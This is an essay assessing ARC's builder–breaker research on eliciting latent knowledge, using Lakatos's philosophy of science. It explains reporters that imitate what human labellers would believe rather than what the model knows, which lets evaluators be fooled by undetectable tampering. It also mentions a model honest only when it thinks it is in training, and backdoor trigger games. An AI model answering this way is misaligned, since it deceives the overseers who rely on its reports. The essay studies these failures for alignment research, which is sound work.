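# The builder–breaker search for a way to elicit latent knowledge: progress or perpetual patching?

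## The problem, and how a research programme can be judged

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to answer questions honestly about facts that it may have worked out but that the people overseeing it cannot see. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report. ARC is a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in the same year, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry.

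ARC searched for a solution through a game with two roles. A "builder" proposes a way to train the model, and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case in which that training would produce a model that gives false answers. The builder then tries again. This search can build up an understanding of the problem, but it can also turn into endless patching, in which each proposal addresses only the last objection. Some critics add that the programme makes no predictions that an experiment could check. Telling progress from patching requires a standard, and Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, worked out two versions of one between 1963 and 1970.

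### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera and many sensors and actuators. Its owner does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is the *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of the forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast the second model rates highly.

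Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence scores well if it keeps the diamond on its pedestal, but also if it lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond when the room is empty. The planner uses only how the forecast looks, so it has no basis for choosing the first kind of sequence over the others.

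One remedy is to install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues consider this a sensible precaution but refuse to rely on it. They argue that extra sensors may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated planner, and that it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

Their alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. Its computation must then account for the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. "Knowledge" here means information like this, which the model computes and uses but the video doesn't show. The important questions are plain ones, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An honest "no" would let the overseers reject the plan without understanding how the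 tampering works.

To get such answers, the designers add a *reporter*, a second output of the model that answers questions using the predictor's computations about what is going on. They can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can see everything that happens. They hope it will then answer honestly in hard cases too.

Christiano and colleagues show how this hope can fail by supposing that the predictor represents the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The human overseers have their own Bayes net, with different variables. Theirs may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's may have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies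 it. A short procedure can translate between them by going through the positions, finding the diamond, and picking the human description that covers that place.

A reporter that carries out this procedure is the *direct translator*. It reads the answer off the predictor's model of the world, and it is the reporter ARC wants. Training may instead produce the *human simulator*, which uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. Where people can see everything that matters, the two reporters give identical answers, so the training examples do not favour either. If the labellers make a mistake, the examples favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. If the planner finds a form of tampering that no person could detect from the video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it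 is still there.

Vaults and diamonds are just a convenient example. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the same problem in language models, which learn to continue text written by people. People often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text may not be the most truthful one, and asking a model what it thinks can produce a misleading answer.

ARC made the problem harder by requiring a training method to work in the worst case, that is, however training happens to shape the model's internals. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also thought the requirement might speed up research, because researchers can test a method against a very simple imagined case instead of waiting for experimental results.

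### From 2021 to 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues expected, with some optimism, that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand clearly what makes it difficult. ARC ran a prize contest for outside proposals during 2022. Late that year, it moved from searching for a training procedure that singles out the direct translator to working on formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. It hoped to use such explanations to detect outputs that arise in an abnormal way.

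In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average behaviour by analysing its structure, at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. ARC calls the conjecture that this is possible the "matching sampling principle". In 2026 it wrote on its website that this principle and similar ideas had considerably changed its technical agenda over about fifteen months.

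Christiano spent part of this period in government, as technical lead of the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back as executive director. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Between the 2021 report and that announcement, ARC had twice changed what it was trying to construct. Researchers might make such a change because they have discovered where the problem lies, or because they are retreating from it.

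### Lakatos on research programmes

Imre Lakatos taught at the London School of Economics alongside Karl Popper, and his account of science began as a repair to Popper's. For Popper, a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it, and scientists should abandon the theory if that observation is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two cases that fit this account badly. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published, but astronomers had accepted his view long before then. Mercury's orbit deviated from the predictions of Newton's mechanics for decades, and astronomers still didn't give up Newton's theory. Lakatos thought they were right to accept both theories despite these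 problems.

Lakatos set out his alternative in the essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Musgrave. He argued that we should judge a series of theories that share a *hard core*, a few central claims that scientists in the programme have decided not to give up. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, the scientists change the belt.

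Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story about a physicist before Einstein. The physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and proposes that an unknown planet is pulling the first one off course. He calculates the unknown planet's mass and orbit and asks an astronomer to look for it. A new telescope, which takes three years to build, finds nothing. The physicist then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet, and asks for a satellite to test the idea. When the satellite finds no cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field has disturbed its instruments. A positive finding at any step would have counted as a triumph for Newton, but the physicist never treats a negative one as evidence against Newton's laws.

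Lakatos did not condemn the changes in this story merely because they look like patches. He judged each one by what it added. He called a change *theoretically progressive* if the new theory predicts an unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if observation then confirms some of those predictions. A programme whose changes do both is progressive; otherwise it is degenerating. Each of the physicist's proposals is theoretically progressive, because it predicts something definite that an instrument could find, but none is empirically progressive. Astronomers succeeded with the same approach in 1846, when they found Neptune by asking what might be pulling Uranus off its path.

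Under this definition, anyone can make a change "progressive" by tacking on an unrelated hypothesis that happens to be true. Lakatos therefore also required changes to come from the programme's *positive heuristic*, a plan laid down early for developing the theory. Newton, for example, first treated the sun as a fixed point orbited by a single planet, also a point. His own third law ruled out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, made the balls spin, and included the planets' pull on each other. He made most of these changes for theoretical reasons, and he knew his early versions were false when he wrote them down.

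From this Lakatos drew three senses in which a change can be *ad hoc*:

- It predicts nothing beyond what its predecessor predicted. Lakatos's example is Galileo's theory that bodies on earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the theories it was meant to improve had allowed.
- It makes new predictions and all of them fail, as happened to the theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater put forward in 1924.
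- It makes new predictions, some of them correct, but has no root in the programme's guiding idea. Lakatos cites the radiation formula that Planck published in 1900.

He also warned against judging a programme too quickly. He wanted every step to add content but required only occasional confirmation, and he held that scientists should not discard a programme before a better one exists. It is reasonable to give a theoretical programme less than five years old some of that patience. Each step should still add content, because anyone can check that as soon as the step appears.

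### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

Physics supplies Lakatos's programmes with observations, whereas ARC's breaker supplies imaginary cases whose mere possibility counts against a method. Mathematics works that way too, and Lakatos's earlier study of mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), fits ARC's search more closely. He wrote it as a dialogue between a teacher and a class about a conjecture of Euler's. Take any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and count its vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F). The conjecture is that

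V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the surface is rubber, removes one face, and stretches the rest flat. With one face gone, the teacher must show that V − E + F is now 1. The next step is to draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still doesn't change. This leaves a single triangle, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

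One counterexample is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 4. Another is a picture frame whose front and back both slope so that each corner joint forms true edges. It has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One pupil, Gamma, demands that the teacher surrender, arguing that a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the teacher concedes that the conjecture is in trouble but keeps the proof. He thinks of a proof as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller ones, which can be worth having even if it doesn't prove the original conjecture.

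Lakatos has the class try several replies. *Monster-barring* redefines the terms so that the awkward object no longer counts. If a polyhedron is by definition a single closed surface, the hollow cube is two polyhedra and the conjecture survives. But the picture frame is still a single closed surface, so excluding it takes another definition, and the next monster will take one more. *Exception-barring* keeps the definition and restricts the claim to safe cases, such as solids without dents or holes. This is honest but wasteful, because it also excludes solids that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block has a dent, yet its 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces still give 2. The restriction also doesn't explain why the formula holds where it does.

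In *lemma-incorporation*, we go back to the proof and look for the step that the counterexample breaks. Here it is the first step, because neither the hollow cube nor the picture frame can be stretched flat after a face is removed. Making that step a condition of the theorem shows which polyhedra obey the formula and why. It also leads to a more general result. For a closed surface with g tunnels through it and no holes in its individual faces, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, and the values for separate surfaces are added together. This gives 0 for the picture frame, 4 for the hollow cube, and −2 for a frame with two windows, which neither counterexample covered.

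All three replies have counterparts in ELK. Someone defending the plan of training on easy questions could bar the monster by insisting that no real network reasons with a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by requiring the method to work if the predictor might reason that way, however improbable that is. A defender could bar exceptions by promising honest answers only where people can check them, but that gives up the cases for which anyone wanted a method. The third reply is to identify the hidden assumption that a reporter which answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly. The human simulator shows that this assumption is false. Stating it helps the next builder see that a better method must either find data on which the human simulator and the direct translator differ or make training favour the direct translator in some other way.

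In 1970 Lakatos connected the two studies by listing monster-barring and exception-barring among the devices people use to rescue a theory without improving it.

### Three tests

Both accounts lead to the same questions about any change in a research programme, whether a new training method, a new definition or a new goal.

1. Does the change claim something new, beyond its escape from the last counterexample?
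2. Has anything since borne out any part of that new claim?
3. Does the change follow from the programme's own guiding idea?

A "no" to each question corresponds to one of Lakatos's senses of ad hoc. It is disputed whether criteria made for physics suit the design of algorithms at all, but the second question plainly needs adapting, because a theoretical programme makes no observations. Four kinds of result can take their place.

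A proof is the firmest evidence of progress, though it may concern a case so simplified that little follows for real networks. A solved instance, in which a method demonstrably works on a problem where earlier methods failed, is stronger evidence if someone other than the method's inventor chose the problem. An experiment on a trained model can show that a predicted failure occurs or that a proposed remedy helps, but it cannot show that a method works in every conceivable case, which is what ARC asked for.

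The fourth kind is a counterexample that proves general. A breaker who constructs a case to defeat one method makes an implicit claim about other methods too. If the case later defeats methods that nobody had thought of at the time, people have learned something about the problem. Christiano and colleagues make a claim of this sort for their Bayes-net case. They say they tried several other simple models of how a predictor might work and found similar counterexamples in all of them. This is weak evidence, because the people who devised the counterexamples also chose the test cases.

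ARC's worst-case demand makes the first question too easy for builders, because every new training method comes with the very large claim that it will work whatever the model's internals turn out to be. Like the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory, a method that the breaker defeats has ample new content, none of it correct. A fair judge should therefore count the round as a patch unless something remains after the defeat, such as a hidden assumption that somebody has now stated or a narrower claim that still stands.

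### What ARC holds fixed

The third test depends on what the guiding idea, or hard core, is. For 2021 the best candidate is the belief that ELK has a solution in the worst case. Training methods could fail one after another without undermining that belief, just as astronomers could propose and reject hidden planets and dust clouds without giving up Newton's laws. The belief rested on the plausible intuition that the predictor has already computed the facts in question, so an honest reporter would only have to translate them.

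Christiano and colleagues treated this core as more open to refutation than Lakatos's Newtonians treated theirs. Lakatos asked what observation would ever have convinced a Newtonian that Newton's theory itself was wrong, and plainly expected no answer. ARC allowed that the game might end with a solution that appears to work on paper, but also that it might end with a test case that defeats every algorithm the researchers can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

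By 2026 Christiano had put the core differently, resting the plan on two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. If someone simulates billiard balls and finds them gathering unexpectedly at one side of the table, there will be a reason, and a person who understands the dynamics well enough could have predicted the result without running the simulation. ARC expects the same of trained neural networks. The second bet is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which for Christiano means not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. He considers the first bet very likely to succeed and gives the second less than even odds.

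The two cores are logically independent. A training method might solve ELK even if some regularities in networks have no explanation, and every regularity might have an explanation that nobody can find in time to use. On a strict reading of Lakatos, ARC has replaced one programme with another. But he also allowed a gentler reading, noting that hard cores take shape slowly through trial and error and that a programme that has begun to degenerate sometimes recovers through a "creative shift" in its positive heuristic. The purpose at least has stayed the same. Christiano still wants to know when a model's good behaviour will fail to carry over to new situations, and his example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

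The newer core also has a timetable. Christiano calls ARC's bet specific and falsifiable, and writes that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months, that is, by August 2027.

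## How the builder–breaker game works

Whether ARC's rounds of building and breaking count as progress depends partly on whether the game's rules are fair. Christiano and colleagues took the rules, with small changes, from "My research methodology", a post from earlier in 2021 in which Christiano described his habit of inventing an alignment method and then looking for a plausible story of how it fails. They also cite a related 2015 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they are more open than he was to strange counterexamples, and they don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. They wanted the game to play a role like that of proof in theoretical subjects or experiment in empirical ones.

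### The rules

A round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training a reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, an imagined world in which the strategy might fail. The description has to cover how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the training data think. It can leave out almost everything else.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
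4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may contest the scenario, either by pressing for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, but often gets to improve the desired reporter first, sometimes using ideas from the breaker's bad reporter.

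A builder can also lose by proposing an impractical method. Training should take about as much computation as it would without the reporter, and the finished model should run about as fast and predict about as well. Without these limits, a builder could propose that people spend centuries working out what every part of the predictor does.

The builder usually starts with a broad idea that many strategies could share, such as using labels only where people are confident, and the breaker looks for one test case that defeats all of those strategies. If the breaker can't find one, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker a more specific strategy to attack.

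The whole game ends either with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of. Neither ending is a proof, since each means only that people searched hard for a counterexample, or for a strategy that survives the test case, and found none.

### The first round

Christiano and colleagues call the first strategy the baseline. As in the SmartVault example, the plan is to train the reporter on easy scenes and hope it answers honestly in hard ones. This seems plausible at first. To forecast the video, the predictor must already work out what is happening, so translating that understanding into human language may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

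The breaker's test case supposes that the predictor and the labellers each reason with a different Bayes net, the kind of diagram introduced in the SmartVault example, which links variables that depend on each other. The predictor starts from the first part of the video and the planned actions. It works out how probable each combination of the other variables is, and uses those probabilities to predict the rest of the video. The labellers do a similar calculation in their own net, except that they have seen the whole video. They then answer the question using the relevant variables in their net.

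In this world, the builder wants the direct translator. The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator, which takes only the video and actions from the predictor's net and repeats the labellers' calculation on them.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes, each with the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can see what happens in every scene, and both reporters answer all 1,000 questions correctly. A strong AI then proposes 100 plans. In 50 of them the diamond stays where it is, in 30 it visibly disappears, and in 20 a thief takes it after tampering with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. If the predictor correctly models what happens in all 100 plans, the direct translator answers every question correctly. The human simulator answers 80 correctly, but it reports that the diamond is safe in 70 plans, including the 20 with a hidden theft. The designers could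 not have learned this from the training scores, which were perfect for both reporters.

Now suppose the labellers misjudged ten of the training scenes and recorded the diamond as safe when it was gone. The human simulator makes the same ten mistakes, so it still agrees with all 1,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer in those ten scenes, so it agrees with only 990 labels. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it now favours the human simulator.

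| Invented example | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 1,000 correct labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreement with 1,000 labels, ten of them wrong | 990 | 1,000 |
| True answers on 100 strong-AI plans | 100 | 80 |

The argument applies only to systematic mistakes, the kind that anyone watching the video would make. If a labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict the error, so both are penalised equally.

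Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the breaker doesn't need them. Even with perfect labels the reporters tie, and it isn't obvious which of them would be found by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. They also expect that a strategy that really favours the direct translator would still work with a few bad labels. If it favoured the translator by the equivalent of 15 labels in the invented example, ten wrong ones would not reverse that preference. They see several ways to reduce the damage from bad labels, including penalising an answer only when a person finds an alternative clearly better, and training a second model to point out how the labeller may have gone wrong.

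The breaker wins this round because the rules put the burden of proof on the builder. Training might not produce the human simulator, but the builder has no argument that it won't.

### What counts as a counterexample

To defeat a strategy, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. A wrong answer alone is not enough, since the model may be ignorant. Christiano and colleagues split this requirement into three conditions.

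- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the case should be a central example of it.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

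A scenario in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake meets all three conditions. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds and rooms understands the question "Is the diamond in the room?" The diamond is clearly no longer in the room, and the model predicted the picture correctly because it accounted for the swap.

The breaker can't use borderline cases. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond, so that case doesn't count. The breaker also can't use a model that understands viruses but has to answer people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, because their idea of miasma is too vague for any answer about it to be unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK. They would already consider a strategy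 very promising if it left the breaker with only doubtful cases.

The restriction helps the builder, but it also makes the breaker's wins more informative. The human simulator gives false answers to even the plainest questions, no matter how well the predictor understands the world, so vague wording can't explain its failure.

### Does the breaker win too easily?

The breaker never has to show that a test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to reason messily, using shortcuts and many different procedures rather than one large Bayes net. They still count the Bayes net as a test case because they think a messy network would probably do something similar in places, and they would find it odd for a reporter to work on messy predictors but fail on a tidy one.

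The breaker must describe a particular test case and a particular bad reporter. Without this rule, a breaker could defeat every proposal by objecting that the trained model may behave well in all the situations its designers considered and badly in one they overlooked. That objection is uninformative because it applies to any method. Christiano and colleagues also exclude silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They expect the usual measures against needlessly complicated models to deal with those.

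A scenario must also be free of contradictions and physically possible. In an earlier round, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. The builder's challenge showed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of what it had to simulate. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI modeled parts of the world at a somewhat lower level than people do. This removed the unnecessary assumption of an atom-by-atom simulation, but the strategy still faced the original difficulty.

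The game has no rule for how much detail makes a scenario concrete enough, though. Nobody can specify every parameter of an imagined network, so at some point the players have to agree that the rest could be filled in.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an online essay about the method, recommends treating the game as cooperative. Both players want a sound plan. The builder is responsible for not missing a plan that would work, and the breaker for not accepting one that would fail. A good breaker therefore looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. By this standard the human simulator is an excellent counterexample, because the same problem arises whenever people train a model on their own judgements. Their feedback fits an exact model of the feedback process as well as it fits what they meant to teach.

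A commenter on the essay objected that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a model that has learned from human data and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker will suggest that the model might come to represent the reward process and pursue that instead of the diamond. The commenter argued that whether this happens depends on details of training that experiments could investigate now. He said players of the game tend to conclude that simple reward training won't work instead of asking which settings make it work.

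The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make that argument. If players treat every counterexample as decisive, the problem may be how they play.

That reply suits the version of the game that *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* also describes, in which the builder claims only that a plan will probably work. There the builder can dismiss a counterexample as improbable, provided the assumption is explicit. ARC's builder must answer even improbable counterexamples. Measurements on existing networks may show that training usually finds the direct translator, but they cannot show that it would do so for every predictor a breaker might describe. The objection is therefore stronger against ARC's version, and how strong it is depends on whether it is worth requiring a plan to work in the worst case.

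### Who decides what a model knows?

The weakest point in the rules is the condition that the model "knows" its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Until then, they write, human judgement is the final arbiter.

They do offer informal criteria for knowledge. One is that some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question and improve the model's predictions by doing so. In the SmartVault, part of the computation would have to vary with whether someone has tampered with the camera, and that would have to make the forecasts more accurate. They don't claim that meeting such criteria guarantees knowledge. A builder may accept that a case meets all the criteria and still argue that the model didn't really know.

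Their main answer is that players must be able to make any move more precise. A player may leave a strategy or counterexample vague, as a mathematician leaves out routine steps of a proof, but the other player can ask for the missing detail. If the first player can't supply it, that suggests the move relied on intuition that the argument doesn't support.

To show that the diamond example passes this test, Christiano and colleagues rebuild it in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The imagined humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They use patterns in these counts to infer objects such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

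The predictor has learned the real rules. It considers whole histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with the counts so far, and assigns a probability to each of the rest. The direct translator calculates the probability that a D is at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of the histories in which the D's pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator turns each history back into counts and calculates what the humans would infer from them. Both procedures fit into a few lines of code. They can disagree when some other arrangement of cells produces the counts that humans associate with a D.

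This is a good answer on behalf of the breaker. In the Game of Life, the predictor's knowledge is a list of histories with probabilities, so nobody needs to argue about what it knows. Real networks have no such list, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the translation between two pictures of the world should be, or even why one should exist. Shared intuition is therefore reliable enough to judge a clear failure, but it would be much less reliable for certifying a success, because someone would have to decide that a model which never gave a plainly false answer had also never concealed anything it knew. Christiano and colleagues foresee this dispute and reply that reaching it would be significant progress, since every strategy so far fails in unambiguous cases.

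### The comparison with codemaking and codebreaking

Cryptographers have long worked in a similar way. One person designs a cipher, others try to break it, and people come to trust the cipher as the attacks fail. At first, cryptographers too had only informal accounts of what an eavesdropper might learn, but in the early 1980s they began to define security exactly. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can beat a coin toss by more than a negligible margin. An attacker who guesses right 60 per cent of the time has broken the scheme, even if it seems secure intuitively. Designers can often also prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

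Christiano has compared his stories with that early stage of cryptography. The comparison supports working informally for a while, but it also shows that the builder in the ELK game has no agreed test to pass and no hard problem that a proof could show the breaker must solve.

ARC later built a game that does have a formal winning condition. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the "trigger", and the same almost everywhere else. A defender then tries to recognise the trigger when it appears as an input. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender wins by succeeding with high enough probability.

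Under these rules, they proved that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently protect that class. The reverse does not hold, and defence is strictly easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size. They also used a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs to show that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size.

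The precision comes from asking a different question. A random draw determines which input is the trigger, so nobody has to decide what the function knows.

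## The report's strategies and the counterexamples to them

The baseline fails because the human simulator answers every training question as well as the direct translator does. A builder can respond by finding questions that the human simulator gets wrong, or by penalising it for the way it arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues try three strategies that improve the training data and five that add a penalty. They have a counterexample to each strategy, but they are much less confident in some than in others.

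### Better data

In the baseline, the people who label a scene know only what they can see. The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene herself. She knows what she did, so her label is correct even where a viewer's would be wrong.

Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera if she went looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. An equally clever viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the viewer gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training, while the direct translator gives the right answer, provided the predictor understood the attack.

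The breaker answers with a more diligent human simulator. It still reasons with human concepts, but it does the best inference it can with them, like a viewer who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. Its inference can't always be perfect, since the operator could encrypt a message that no viewer could decipher in a reasonable time, but it doesn't need to be. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have identified the operator's trick, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also answers wrongly. Either way, the scene doesn't favour the direct translator.

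The two reporters give different answers only later, when a powerful AI uses knowledge that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack in which a harmless-looking series of actions corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting an undiscovered property of transistors. No human concept covers this, so the diligent simulator reports that all is well. More scenes from human operators would not help, because an operator who exploited the property would probably have discovered it by accident and would be as surprised as the viewers.

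The builder's second improvement is to teach people what they are missing. AI assistants could help them run experiments and consider new hypotheses, so that a better-informed operator can set up and label harder scenes. Proposed ways to keep such assistants honest include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues know these methods may fail but assume for the sake of argument that they work. This makes their counterexample more informative, because nobody can answer it by building more honest assistants.

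The counterexample is that people and their assistants, who learn through steps that people understand, may need more computation to reach the knowledge that the predictor gained through gradient descent. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

The rules of the game allow little more computation than it takes to train the predictor alone. The assistants may therefore use up this budget before people understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce would then give the expected answer to every training question but miss any tampering that relied on what those people don't understand.

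This argument would fail without the limit on resources. It also relies on the possibility, which nobody has demonstrated, that gradient descent can learn things that groups of people can't. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat the argument by ruling this out, but they don't see how.

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use it to choose their own beliefs. This third improvement is called *imitative generalization*. It searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net, estimates how well someone who adopted each change would predict the videos, and lowers the score of changes that people consider improbable. People then adopt the best change and use it to operate the vault and label what happens. In the ideal case they end up with the best model that the available resources allow, so a reporter that simulates less knowledgeable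 people gets some of the labels wrong.

This strategy works only if the new model keeps familiar concepts while adding unfamiliar ones. It might explain transistors, for instance, and leave the concept of a diamond unchanged. But the model that forecasts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could forecast every video and still be unable to label whether the diamond is in the room. It could be even worse if the variables kept their names but changed their meanings, because people might not notice.

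### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues compare this predicament to being given the code for our universe by the aliens who simulate it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules. But if people had the code and could watch themselves walking around in the simulation, they might need only a few years to find out which parts of it are people and chairs. The right match might even be obvious once someone found it.

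To turn that hope into a solution, Christiano and colleagues want a procedure by which people would recognise the right match for any model a breaker proposes. They would accept one that nobody would ever have time to carry out, but they don't yet have one. A search for the match that best fits human labels could produce the human simulator again.

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining problem *ontology identification*, an ontology being the set of concepts in which someone describes the world. In this special case of ELK, the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the challenge is to find the correspondence. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, who had worked on the problem long before. The report's version is narrower because it requires only correct answers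 to plain questions.

The easiest mismatch to picture is one of scale, such as a predictor that models atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use such examples for their simplicity but don't consider them likely. A predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread through a society without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description, in which the predictor's computation doesn't divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept.

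Ontology identification is only part of ELK. A predictor might, for example, train a small model while making a forecast, and the reporter would have to elicit knowledge from that model as well. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

The shared outcome of the three rounds on data suggests a general claim, though the rounds could look like patching because the breaker's reporter each time simulates a human who knows a bit more than the last. If training rewards a reporter only for its answers, a reporter that predicts what the labeller would say can do as well as an honest one. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the builder would have to use information about how the reporter works inside.

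A proof published more than four years later supports this conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows show which variables affect which, with extra nodes for an AI system's decisions and reward. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the reward for an answer about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

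They call a system robustly capable if it would choose the best available policy under any change to its environment. They prove that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluation process instead of an honest one, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

In these terms, all three improvements to the data let the developers observe more variables. Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Their theorem is the kind of later confirmation that Lakatos's second test requires, because a different group proved it for training strategies in general. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest system, but not how often training would go wrong. Friedl and colleagues also find circumstances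 in which correct feedback does reward honesty. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that favour one capable system over another because of how each computes its answers, which the remaining five strategies try to do.

### Penalising the simulator's complexity

All five use the same formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their sample code, but the exact value doesn't matter in the simplest case, where the labels contain no mistakes. Both reporters then have the same loss on the answers, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

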